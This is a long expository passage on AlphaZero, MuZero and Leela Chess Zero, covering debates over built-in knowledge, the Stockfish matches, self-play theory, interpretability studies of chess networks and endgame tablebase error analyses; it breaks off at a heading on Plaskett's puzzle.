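In chess, AlphaZero also played without the opening book, endgame tablebases and many search shortcuts of a conventional engine. Silver and colleagues thought some of these would probably make it stronger, but they left them out to test self-play alone. Tablebases are calculated exactly rather than drawn from human judgment, and a program that uses them cannot go wrong in the positions they cover. DeepMind gave up that guarantee when it left them out along with the human knowledge.

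Silver and colleagues list the knowledge AlphaZero was still given. The network's layout matched the grid of the board. The program had the exact rules, and used them to generate positions during the search, recognise the end of a game, and encode details such as castling and repetition. The typical number of legal moves determined how much random noise was added in training, and a typical game length determined when a long chess or shogi game was stopped and called a draw.

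Some of this knowledge hardly mattered. For chess, the designers described each move by its starting square and one of 73 ways of moving, which gives 8 × 8 × 73 = 4,672 possibilities. When they used a plain list of moves instead, training was slightly slower and the final result almost identical. Knowledge of Go's symmetries was also unnecessary. AlphaGo Zero had turned each training position into eight by rotating and reflecting it. *Learning to Play* points out that AlphaZero did not do this, yet was slightly stronger. However, it was compared with a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for only three days, and DeepMind eventually trained AlphaGo Zero for far longer.

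The tree search mattered much more. Without it, AlphaGo Zero's rating fell by more than 2,000 points, to about the level DeepMind's chart gives for the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion Fan Hui. Even the network that played without search had learned from moves that a search had chosen.

In 2020 DeepMind's MuZero removed the rules from the search as well. It learns one function that turns the current board into an internal state, another that predicts the state after each move, and a third that gives a policy and a value for any such state. The search runs entirely on these predictions. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess, shogi and Go and also learned Atari video games. It still relied on the real game for the legal moves at each turn and the final result, so it did not learn entirely without rules. Both systems can misjudge a position, but AlphaZero's search applies the real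 rules and so only reaches positions that are possible in the game, while MuZero's can also reach predicted states that match no possible position.

Ladders show what can happen when designers remove a specific piece of knowledge. The first AlphaGo received a map of the moves that would capture or save stones in a ladder. AlphaGo Zero had to discover ladders, and did so late. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024) list ideas it learned sooner, including opening play, capturing races, and the life and death of groups.

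The network's design may explain the delay. Each layer combines a point with its immediate neighbours, so information about a distant stone travels one point per layer. Silver and colleagues say this local structure suits Go, whose rules depend on adjacent points, but a ladder can run across the whole board. A network with enough layers can carry information that far, so it could learn ladders, but the built-in structure probably made local patterns easier to learn first.

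### The matches against Stockfish

In its first matches, each of 100 games at one minute per move, AlphaZero beat the leading program in all three games:

| Game | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish 8 | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, 3 days of training | 60 | n/a | 40 |

In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 70 million. AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish, 25 of them with the white pieces.

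Many chess programmers, including Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, objected to the conditions of AlphaZero's match against Stockfish. Stockfish normally varies how long it spends on each move, but the match fixed the time at one minute. It had only 1 gigabyte of memory for storing search results, which is little for a program running on 64 processor threads. It was also a year-old version and had no opening book. The two programs ran on such different hardware that nobody could say whether they had equal computing power.

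DeepMind answered most of these complaints with a 1,000-game match, published in 2018, which AlphaZero won by 155 games to 6. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish had 32 gigabytes of memory and endgame tablebases. AlphaZero also won additional matches against a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong opening book. Its margin in the 1,000-game match was smaller than in the first match, though. Counting draws as half, AlphaZero scored 57%, equivalent to a lead of about 50 Elo, down from 64%, or about 100 Elo.

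A lead of 50 Elo is less than the roughly 90 Elo that Stockfish later gained from its first neural network, NNUE, though the comparison is rough because the figures come from different opponents and time limits. NNUE was not self-taught, so a learned evaluation can apparently make an engine much stronger even when it is not learned from scratch.

The matches are also weak evidence of how either program would do against perfect play. *Truth From Zero?* (2017), a blog post from the month of the first results, discusses how to compare AlphaZero with games for which perfect play is known. Silver and colleagues tested a wider range of positions by playing a 100-game match from each of the 12 most popular human openings, and AlphaZero beat Stockfish from all of them. But it had already played all these openings often in training.

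### Does tree search count as built-in knowledge?

The best-known case against building in human knowledge is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning. He argues that researchers tend to plan as if their computing power were fixed, which makes human knowledge look like the best way to improve a program. This knowledge does help at first, he says, but progress from it levels off, and as computing gets cheaper, methods that can use more computation overtake it. He names two such methods, search and learning, and takes his examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

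His chess example is less clear-cut than he suggests. Deep Blue won with massive search, but it also had about 8,000 hand-made features. Go fits his argument better, because decades of hand-coding strategy had produced much weaker programs.

A year earlier, the psychologist Gary Marcus had drawn almost the opposite conclusion from the same programs. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, disputes DeepMind's claim that AlphaGo Zero started "tabula rasa", as a blank slate. He describes any thinking system by the formula

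cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

where a stands for built-in algorithms, r for built-in ways of representing things, k for built-in knowledge, and e for experience. A true blank slate would have no r or k and almost no a. By this standard AlphaGo Zero had a great deal built in. Its programmers supplied the tree search, the board structure, the rules, the handling of symmetry, and the convolutional layers, which let a network recognise the same pattern anywhere on the board.

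Sutton and Marcus agree about what is in the program but disagree about how to classify it. Sutton counts search as a general method because it works in many fields and improves with more computation. Marcus counts it as built in because people supplied it and the program did not learn it. Both descriptions are accurate, so AlphaZero's success alone cannot settle the argument. It can test a prediction about which parts a designer can remove without making the program play worse.

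DeepMind's earlier Atari program was closer to a blank slate, with no game rules, board representation or tree search. Marcus assumed that it could not have mastered Go unaltered, and inferred that AlphaGo's strength came partly from its extra structure. He also predicted that a system able to handle both Atari and board games would need more built-in machinery than either program had. MuZero went against this prediction by handling both with fewer built-in rules than AlphaZero, but it kept the tree search, which Marcus had called vital for game playing.

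The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He argues that learning moves human work elsewhere but doesn't remove it. People still design the network and the training procedure, and in image recognition they also collect and label the examples. Brooks also says that training takes so much computing that only very large companies can afford it. AlphaZero doesn't need labelled examples, because the rules of the game determine who won, so his argument applies mainly to its design and cost.

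Training a strong Go program has since become much cheaper. In *Eric Jang – Building AlphaGo from scratch* (Patel, 2026), the robotics researcher Eric Jang, who rebuilt AlphaGo during a sabbatical, says that by 2020 the open-source program KataGo had cut the computing needed to train a strong Go player by a factor of 40. Work that once took a DeepMind team and millions of dollars now takes a few thousand dollars of rented computing. The lower cost weakens Brooks's objection for Go, though KataGo's designers supplied some knowledge of the game, such as a map of ladders.

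In the introduction to the interview, Patel calls AlphaGo the "cleanest worked example" of search, learning from experience and self-play. Patel says the tree search suggests a strictly better move at every turn, so the program doesn't have to work out afterwards which moves won the game. This is usually true, but a search with a low prior on the right move can recommend a worse policy than the one it started from.

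Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell, takes a more sober view, describing AlphaGo as a combination of fairly standard parts. She reports that the general MuZero approach improved video compression at YouTube and memory allocation on chips by about 4% each. Versions specialised for other problems, including chip layout and matrix multiplication, brought gains of 5–30%. The problems differ too much for a direct comparison, but human specialisation is evidently still useful. People can also check the answers to some of these problems. A program can verify that a new multiplication method is correct, however it was found, but no such check exists for most chess moves.

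### Strength is not trust

Sutton's argument is about performance, and he doesn't claim that the winning programs will also be the most robust in the worst case or the easiest to understand. He calls the contents of minds "irredeemably complex". If he is right, people who want the strongest player may have to accept a strategy they can't read. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Sutton and David Silver, who led the AlphaZero work, call for AI that learns mainly from its own experience instead of human data. They acknowledge that moving away from human ways of thinking could make such systems harder to interpret.

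Marcus connects built-in knowledge with safety. A young ibex on a cliff can't safely learn about falling by trial and error, and he suggests that a mixture of built-in skills and learning may be more robust than learning alone. His example depends on mistakes being dangerous. In a simulated game mistakes are harmless, so a program can learn from millions of them, provided it encounters the situations in which it would go wrong.

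Learning from scratch is also arguably safer because it avoids copying human errors, including some that experts have shared for decades. For about 30 years, nearly all backgammon experts played certain opening rolls by moving a checker to a spot where the opponent could easily hit it. TD-Gammon rated a different move higher, a few top players tried it successfully in tournaments, and it became the standard choice. The tournament results are important evidence because TD-Gammon's own analysis, which also supported the move, came from thousands of games against itself and could have repeated the program's mistakes.

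Training on human games can also bias a program against good moves. The policy trained on human play assigned a probability of about 1 in 10,000 to AlphaGo's most famous move against Lee, move 37 of the second game. AlphaGo's search found the move anyway, but search cannot always overcome such a low prior.

The theoretical case starts with a procedure called fictitious play. Two players play the same game repeatedly, and each time both choose the strategy that does best against the average of the opponent's past play. In 1951 the mathematician Julia Robinson proved that in any finite two-player zero-sum game, the exploitability of these averages approaches zero.

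The theorem's guarantee covers the average of all the past players, but not the latest one, as rock-paper-scissors shows. Suppose a program starts with rock, then always plays the best reply to its own past choices, switching to a new choice whenever two are equally good. In the first six rounds it plays rock once, paper twice and scissors three times. An opponent who always picked rock against this mixture would win three rounds in six and lose two, so the exploitability of the average is 1/6 per round. That figure approaches zero as play continues. But the program's newest strategy is always a single fixed choice, which has an exploitability of 1.

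DeepMind's AlphaZero trains only against its current network, and the network it has when training ends, after 700,000 steps, plays the matches. The first AlphaGo trained against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, which is closer to fictitious play. AlphaGo Zero generated its games with the best version so far, and replaced that version only when a new one won at least 55% of the games between them. Both earlier methods gave some protection against a new version that had forgotten how to beat an old one.

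The theorem also assumes that each player finds the exact best reply, but AlphaZero's limited search can miss the reply that would expose a weakness. The theorem lets players choose separately for each situation, whereas a neural network uses the same weights for all of them. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that this may introduce "spurious approximation errors". Averaging in the search does not cancel these errors when similar positions share them.

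The most serious gap is that self-play mostly visits positions its own moves produce, while a best reply must account for every possible line of play. Tesauro warned in 1995 that without dice, a program might explore only a narrow part of the game and develop a "horrible strategy" that still looks consistent when it plays itself. Researchers had already seen such failures in checkers and Go. Tesauro recommended adding randomness, as AlphaZero does, but this still leaves most of the game unexplored. Wang and colleagues' attack on KataGo succeeded by steering games into positions that self-play had handled badly.

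Even if the program converged exactly, it would be only a champion in Zhou and Riis's sense, not an expert, because the theorem does not cover positions that the program's own strategy never allows.

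## Chess concepts inside self-taught networks

AlphaZero learned chess without being given definitions of a passed pawn, a pin or a safe king. Researchers have looked for these concepts in the activations of self-taught chess networks, and have altered activations to see whether the networks' moves change.

### Reading concepts with a linear probe

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network throughout a million-step training run. They defined a concept as any rule that assigns a number to a position, such as 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. The main part of the network has 20 layers, each producing 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 activations. For every layer, the team trained probes to estimate a concept's value from that layer's activations alone.

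The probe is a weighted sum, like a hand-coded evaluation, but it adds up activations instead of features that people chose:

g(z) = w·z + b

Here z is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. Training chooses w and b to minimise

average of (g(z) − c)² + λ(‖w‖₁ + |b|)

where c is the concept's true value and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' sizes, ignoring their signs. The first term penalises wrong estimates. The second drives most of the weights to zero, so the probe has to make do with a small share of the activations. The probe is simple on purpose. A more powerful one could work out from the locations of the pieces whether a pawn is passed, and its success would then say little about the network.

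Many of the concepts came from the hand-written evaluation of Stockfish 8, the engine that AlphaZero beat in its first chess match. They included material, mobility, king safety, threats, passed pawns and the total score. The team added 116 concepts of its own, including forks, pins and details of pawn structure. The team typically trained each probe on 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on 30,000 others.

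For concepts with a range of values, the team measured accuracy by r². An r² of 1 means perfect estimates, and 0 means estimates no better than always guessing the average. At an r² of 0.75, the probe's squared errors add up to a quarter of those from always guessing the average.

The team used two controls, a probe trained only on the network's input and a probe trained to predict random numbers. The second shows whether 16,384 activations are enough to fit any target. The team also probed the network at many stages of training, which allows a comparison with versions that had barely learned anything.

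The results varied by concept:

| Concept | Where and when the probes could read it |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's total score | Very poorly early in training; r² above 0.75 after 10 layers from 64,000 steps onwards |
| Whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move | Increasingly well through the whole depth of the trained network |
| Threats and material imbalance, as Stockfish scores them | Best in an early layer of the trained network, then much worse |
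| Number of pieces one side has | Easily everywhere, including from the input |
| Number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop | Poorly everywhere |

Many concepts began to be readable at around 32,000 training steps, when AlphaZero's choice of opening moves was also changing quickly. A second training run produced a similar pattern. Some concepts become harder to read in later layers, and McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network either discards the information after using it or stores it in a form that cannot be recovered with a weighted sum.

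Most of the concepts that the probes predict poorly concern pawns, but this is weak evidence that the network lacks those concepts. If the network marks a capturable piece by a high activation on that piece's square, a complete probe would need a weight for each of the 64 squares. The penalty on weights may leave only the weights for squares where such captures are common. This may affect pawn concepts most because there are more pawns than any other piece.

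The team examined the positions where the probes' estimates of Stockfish's score were furthest off. In all 12 where the estimate was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore a pending capture because its search has already played it out. AlphaZero's search may call the network to evaluate a position halfway through an exchange, so the network needs to represent pending captures.

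### Why a readable concept may go unused

A probe can detect passed pawns perfectly from an activation that never affects the network's moves because every later weight attached to it is zero. A probe can also succeed by detecting something correlated with the concept. Passed pawns are more common in endgames, so a probe could detect them better than chance in a network that represented only the number of pieces left.

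A probe may be detecting something that occurs alongside a concept rather than the concept itself, and testing it on new positions does not rule this out if the two also occur together there. Changing only the concept and observing the network's output would help, but chess concepts are hard to change separately. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a pinned queen, which shields its own king from attack. Moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check, so either could cause a change in the output. Altering the network's activations directly avoids this problem, but may put the network into a state that no real position produces.

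*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) compared what probes could read inside an AlphaZero-style Hex player with what the player did on the board. In Hex, two players take turns filling cells on a grid of hexagons, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. A basic idea in the game is the bridge, a pair of pieces that are not adjacent but share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent fills one of those cells, the player can fill the other to connect the two pieces.

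The team tested nine such concepts on a 9 × 9 board. As a control for the probes, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same way, which kept the information but destroyed the shapes that matter in Hex. They built 100 boards per concept for the behavioural tests. In the bridge test, the opponent attacks the bridge and the program loses unless it completes the connection.

By the end of training, the program used all the concepts that help a player connect pieces, and probes could detect them. It did worse with dead cells, empty cells that cannot affect who wins, whoever fills them. Probes detected these less well, and the program still wasted moves on them in about a quarter of the tests. A program rewarded only for winning is not penalized for filling a dead cell once the result is settled. Human players find the concept useful and can prove that a cell is dead in some patterns,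 but self-play did little to reward learning it.

Lovering and colleagues also found that the program's play improved before the probes' accuracy did, and that the program passed the tests with search before its policy network passed them alone. Search probably found the right replies by calculation, and the network was then trained to produce them. The test boards were artificial, with random extra pieces, and may never have come up in self-play, so passing is some evidence that the concepts carried over to unfamiliar positions. But a program could also pass all the connection tests using a cruder rule of blocking any chain that is about to win. The team did not alter any activations, so the agreement between probes and play is only a correlation.

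### Patching one square at a time

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) altered activations in the policy network of Leela Chess Zero to test whether it considers future moves when it runs without tree search. The network was trained on data that an earlier Leela network had generated through self-play and search. It is a transformer, the type of network used in language models, and each of its 15 layers has 768 activations for each square of the board. Researchers can therefore change what the network has stored about one square without changing the others.

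In one of their puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network chooses the sacrifice by looking ahead, it should have stored something important on h4, although no piece has moved there yet. The team tested this with activation patching:

1. It ran the network on the original puzzle and recorded the probability of the correct first move.
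2. It made a corrupted copy of the board by changing one square or the location of one piece. It selected changes that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected a weaker network, so the difference was likely to matter for tactics and not for simple rules of thumb.
3. It ran the network on the corrupted board and saved the activations.
4. It ran the original puzzle again, but at one layer it replaced the activations for one square with the saved ones.
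5. It let the remaining layers run normally and measured how far the log odds of the correct move, ln(p / (1 − p)), had fallen.

The team repeated the last two steps for every square and layer. At layer 10, replacing the activations on the destination of the player's second move (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce its probability from 50% to 13%. Among squares with no obvious role, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55, equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%. In the early layers the square that differed between the two boards mattered most, and in the late layers the destination of the first move did.

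A transformer moves information between squares through attention heads, each of which has 64 × 64 weights that set how much every square receives from every other. One head often carried information from the destination of the player's second move to the destination of the first. Setting the weight for that transfer to zero, out of about 1.5 million such weights in the network, lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A probe could predict where the player's second move would go with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

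The choice of puzzles limits what these figures show. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and discarded those that a weaker Leela network could solve, because simple rules of thumb might be enough for these. They also discarded those that the main network failed, because they had no reason to expect that network to represent the right continuation. This left 22,500, or one in 40. In 83% of these, compared with 47% of the original set, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other 17%. The study shows that the network uses look-ahead in some hard tactical positions that it gets right, but can't show how often the network does so in ordinary play or how reliable the look-ahead is.

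*Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues against the stronger claim that the network learned to search, which normally means comparing several lines of play. Jenner and colleagues had tested only for a single line and listed this as a limitation.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined longer and branching lines in the same network. Probes could still detect the player's fourth move, six half-moves after the first, but with much lower accuracy. Cruz also collected 609 puzzles with two good first moves that the network rated about equally. Disrupting the activations on the square where one move's follow-up would land often made the network more likely to choose the other move. One would expect this if the network compared the two lines, although the effects were smaller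 than those for a single line.

Cruz's other results make the look-ahead seem less general. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues identified was important when the opponent captured on the square of the first move, but much less so in other patterns. It also mattered more in lines that ended in checkmate, while another head was more active in lines that didn't. A hand-written search applies the same procedure to every legal position, whereas this network seems to have several mechanisms, each for certain types of position. Cruz concludes that the experiments cannot show whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

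### Solutions that the last layers override

Even when the look-ahead works, the network may not play the move it has found. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read a complete set of move probabilities from every layer of the same Leela network by removing the contributions of all later layers and passing the activations to the part that outputs moves. In a tournament between the resulting players, ratings rose from 351 for the input to 1,117 at layer 11 and 2,268 for the full network, so more than half of the improvement came in the last three layers.

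In other puzzles, an intermediate layer gave the winning move the highest probability, but the full network chose a different move. The researchers call these forgotten puzzles. Using selection rules like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. They included only puzzles where the network would find all the later moves once the first was played for it.

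The network still looked ahead in the forgotten puzzles. A probe could predict the player's second move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles, and patching had similar but somewhat smaller effects. In 97% of cases, the network's value output rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move it chose. About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of them the network chose a quiet move instead of the winning one.

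Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe moves, sensible in most games but wrong in these positions. To test this, they used Stockfish's old evaluation terms again, this time to find a direction in the activations that makes the network give more weight to the opponent's threats. Pushing the activations the opposite way at layer 13 recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 new solutions and 129 new failures. Pushing in random directions had much less effect.

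The experiment shows that this direction affects the moves, but not that the change simply removed an override. With the change, the network also solved about a third of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Chess puzzles often reward sacrifices and other forcing moves, so bolder play would help with many of them whether or not the network had already found the solution. The researchers do not describe how the last layers carry out the override, and they ran these experiments on only one network.

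They did rule out one explanation, that training had taught Leela to prefer the wrong moves in these positions. When they ran Leela's self-play search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. Training on these positions would therefore have pushed the policy towards the solution, but the positions had probably never come up. The full engine can also find many of the solutions with enough search, although the last layer's preference means it has to search more.

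Finding a correct calculation inside a network doesn't guarantee that the network will play the correct move. However, the errors follow a pattern. In the general set, sacrifices occurred in 57% of the forgotten puzzles but only 26% of the solved ones. A person could therefore predict that the network without search is more likely to miss a winning sacrifice than a winning quiet move.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

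Probes can find only concepts that somebody has already defined. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas in AlphaZero that people might not have. They represented each idea as a concept vector, a direction in the network's activations. They searched without human labels, looking for directions that separate the lines of play AlphaZero's search preferred from those it rejected.

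A direction found this way might be meaningless or impossible to learn. According to Vzglyad's *Физик описал антиутопию будущего науки из-за ИИ* (2026), a Russian newspaper report on the research, the team selected concepts that were new to people and checked whether they could be taught to a weaker network. The team then gave grandmasters positions from games in which AlphaZero had applied these concepts. The grandmasters had to learn from the examples without a verbal explanation.

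Four top grandmasters took part, and all four got better at solving positions representing the concepts. If each player had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would have improved by chance one time in 16. Players may also improve just by practising one kind of puzzle. Separating that effect from learning from AlphaZero would require a comparison with similar players who practised without seeing its choices. The study is good evidence that a few experts can learn something from AlphaZero's moves, but it can't show how much most players would learn or whether the grandmasters' ideas matched the network's.

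In November 2026 the science journalist Grace Huckins used this experiment in an *MIT Technology Review* article on whether people can understand what neural networks learn. The article, an excerpt from her book *The Prediction Revolution*, also covers the worries of Mario Krenn, who studies the use of AI in physics at the University of Tübingen. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports that Krenn expects computers to produce solutions that physicists can't understand, probably soon. He calls this the "dystopia of future science" and considers it unacceptable, because the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles. But he thinks new tools, perhaps based on AI, could break such solutions into manageable parts.

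Been Kim of Google DeepMind, who worked on both the probing study and the grandmaster study, showed in 2018 that popular methods for interpreting networks did not explain how the networks worked. She later turned from describing whole networks to the more modest aim of passing on some of what they contain. She borrowed the idea of a "zone of proximal development" from education research, the things a student can learn with a teacher's help but not yet alone.

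Krenn's standard is harder to meet than Kim's. The grandmasters' comments suggested that they partly understood the ideas behind AlphaZero's moves, but it is difficult to judge how fully, according to Newsroom America. Vzglyad reports that Kim concedes that chess puzzles have no obvious equivalent in science, and that a scientist would hardly be satisfied with solving problems by a method they couldn't explain to colleagues.

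### How strong the evidence for abstraction is

There is strong evidence that researchers can read human chess concepts from self-taught networks. It covers many concepts, two training runs of AlphaZero and comparisons with the raw input, so it is hard to defend the claim that such players have no high-level ideas.

The evidence that these concepts determine the moves is narrower. It comes mostly from a single Leela network and concerns future moves in tactical puzzles. The steering experiment adds some evidence about threats and king safety, but it used Stockfish's definitions, which may not match what the network represents. For most of the concepts that McGrath and colleagues could read from AlphaZero's activations, nobody in these studies tested whether changing those activations would change the move.

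There is little evidence that the concepts hold in unfamiliar positions, which are the ones that matter most for predicting failures. AlphaZero never trained on the human games that supplied the probes' test positions, but most of those positions were ordinary. Cruz suggests testing look-ahead on positions absent from the training data, or in chess with slightly different rules. The forgotten puzzles come closest to such a test. Look-ahead carried over to these positions, which were probably not in Leela's training data, but the choice of move did not.

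## Leela Chess Zero checked against exact answers

Endgame tablebases cover every position with only a few pieces, so researchers can use them to count all of a program's mistakes in those positions and look for what the mistakes have in common. Puzzle collections are a biased sample, because somebody chose each position for its striking solution. A group at the University of Alberta used tablebases to study the mistakes of Leela Chess Zero, whose networks anyone can download.

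### Endgames with three and four pieces

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested two Leela networks on endgames with three and four pieces, counting the kings. The weak network had barely begun training and had a self-play rating of 1,717. The strong one was the best of its series up to May 2021, with a self-play rating of 3,062. The researchers left out positions where every move leads to the same result. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss, so a slow win was still correct.

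The strong network made these mistakes (each side also has a king):

| Endgame | Positions | Mistakes by the policy alone | Mistakes with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn against bare king | 8,596 | 5 | 0 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 |
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 |
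| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 |

The strong network made no mistakes with a queen or a rook against a bare king. Across the six four-piece endgames, its policy alone was wrong in about one in 430 positions, and its policy with search in about one in 29,000. The weak network's policy was wrong in 10% of positions. Search cut this to 0.8%, still worse than the strong network without search.

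Haque and colleagues sorted positions by the number of half-moves to checkmate. For draws, they used the longest loss a wrong move could lead to. In queen against rook, Leela with search went wrong only in the deeper positions. The policy alone tended to do worse at depths with few positions. It also did worse on draws, which make up only 3.4% of the positions in that endgame. It misplayed 2% of them, about eight times its average error rate there.

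This suggests that the network learned the usual cases well and the exceptions less well. But the team measured how rare each depth is in the tablebase, not in Leela's training games, so the link to training is a plausible guess.

Search did not always help. In one position, the policy gave 35.6% to a winning pawn move and 34.8% to a king move that only draws. The value network rated the king move higher, and Leela chose it in every search of up to 1,600 simulations. It settled on the pawn move only from about 2,700 simulations. In another position, the policy and the value network both favoured the wrong move, and Leela took about 12,000 simulations to find a right one. Where the value network was accurate, a few simulations were enough to correct the policy. Errors in the value network are therefore the most likely to survive a search, and a short search that confirms a move is weak evidence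 that the move is right.

*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compared a later version of Leela with Stockfish 15.1, which used a neural evaluation, on endgames with three to five pieces. Without search, Leela made mistakes in 1.32% of won positions and 1.07% of drawn ones, compared with 1.47% and 1.67% for Stockfish. Leela did better in most four-piece endgames, and Stockfish in most five-piece ones. In four of the cases where the engines had differed most, letting both search 400 positions greatly improved their play and narrowed the gap.

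The comparison puts Stockfish at a disadvantage, though. The team set both engines to an Elo rating of 2,850, and in Stockfish that setting deliberately weakens play to hundreds of points below full strength.

### Checking an engine against itself

Tablebases stop at seven pieces. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, look for errors in fuller positions without knowing the right answer. Suppose two positions must have the same true value v*, and an engine gives them the scores v₁ and v₂. Then

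|v₁ − v₂| ≤ |v₁ − v*| + |v₂ − v*|

If the scores differ by 0.5, at least one of them is wrong by 0.25 or more, although the check doesn't reveal which.

The team applied four such checks to Leela, with 400 search visits per position and scores from −1 to +1. The last three columns show how often the scores differed by more than the stated amount:

| Check | Change that should not affect the score | Above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 |
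|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformation | Rotate or reflect a board that has no pawns and no castling | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | Play the move the engine rates best | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | Play the only legal move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Mirroring | Give each side the other's position | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The first check used 200,000 artificial positions without pawns, because such positions are rare in strong games. The others used 400,000 middlegame positions from master-level play. Small differences in evaluation after a recommended move are legitimate, since the result becomes a little more certain as the game goes on, but large ones are errors.

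Leela's good result on mirroring probably has little to do with training. AlphaZero-style programs encode the board from the viewpoint of the player to move, so both versions of a mirrored position produce almost the same input. But the network had to learn from examples that direction stops mattering once the pawns are gone, and its scores reflect this only approximately.

More search makes Leela more consistent, but slowly. Its score changed by more than 0.25 after a recommended move in 11.2% of cases with a single network evaluation, 0.2% with 400 visits and 0.03% with 3,200. Increasing the search eightfold, from 400 visits to 3,200, reduced failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on how large a change counts as a failure.

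Random sampling also understates the worst cases. Fluri and colleagues searched for them with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly kept the boards with the largest differences, exchanged pieces between them and made small random changes. At 1,600 visits, the difference was above 0.5 on 0.05% of random boards and on between 0.2% and 0.5% of the boards the algorithm produced in three runs.

Stockfish 15.1 still contained its hand-coded evaluation as well as the neural one, so the team could compare the two. To match Leela's strength, Stockfish had to search about 81,000 positions per move with the neural evaluation and 4.1 million with the hand-coded one. At equal strength, the hand-coded version was more consistent, but that changed when both searched the same number of positions. These are the shares of differences above 0.5:

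| Stockfish evaluation | Positions searched | Recommended move | Board transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 81,000 | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| Hand-coded | 4.1 million | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Hand-coded | 81,000 | 1.2% | 6.9% |

The extra search, and not the hand-written formula, seems to have made the difference. The formula did especially badly on rotated boards, perhaps because many of its terms depend on which way a player is facing, such as a bonus for a piece far up the board. (Stockfish and Leela convert their scores differently, so the two engines' percentages are not comparable.)

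An engine can pass all four checks and still be wrong, because it may misjudge both versions of a position in the same way, so a bad failure is more informative than a pass. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) applied the rotation check to six language models asked to evaluate chess positions. The best model's two evaluations were within three pawns of each other for only 10.6% of the 500 pairs.

### Two positions that mislead the policy network

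Zhou and Riis built a chess position to test whether counting was a cause of error, as suspected. On the right side of the board, whoever has to move there loses, so both players want to keep making harmless pawn moves on the left until the other runs out. White's pawn on a2 has two empty squares between it and the black pawn blocking it, and the pawn on c3 has three.

The winning move is c3–c4. It leaves two free squares on each file, and White can answer every black advance with an equal one on the other file, so Black runs out first. Leela's policy network gave this move a probability of 20.7% and gave a2–a4, which loses, 50.4%. After a2–a4, Black moves the c-pawn one square, leaving two free squares. Each side takes one, and White runs out. The value network rated the moves correctly, giving White a 90.3% chance of winning after c3–c4 and 18.4% after a2–a4, so the search found c3–c4 within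 three visits.

The position is meant to imitate Nim with heaps of three and two counters, where a player may take one or two counters from a heap. Under that rule, the move the policy rates highest would also win. White would take both counters from the smaller heap, and whatever Black then took from the other three, White could take the rest. On the chessboard that move fails only because the pawn on c3 has left its starting square and can no longer advance two squares at once. The policy's error may come from that detail rather than from the counting, so the position is weak evidence of a general problem with parity.

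The forced mate in five that Leela missed after more than a million visits is more serious. The policy preferred a rook check, at 35.9%, to the correct rook move, and the value network rated the two almost equally, at 0.29 and 0.27. Unlike in the pawn position, the value network's first evaluation didn't indicate a forced win, so Leela had to find the later moves of the mate before the first one could stand out. An alpha-beta search doesn't need high intermediate scores to keep searching, and a mate in five is only nine half-moves deep.

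### Plaskett's puzzle

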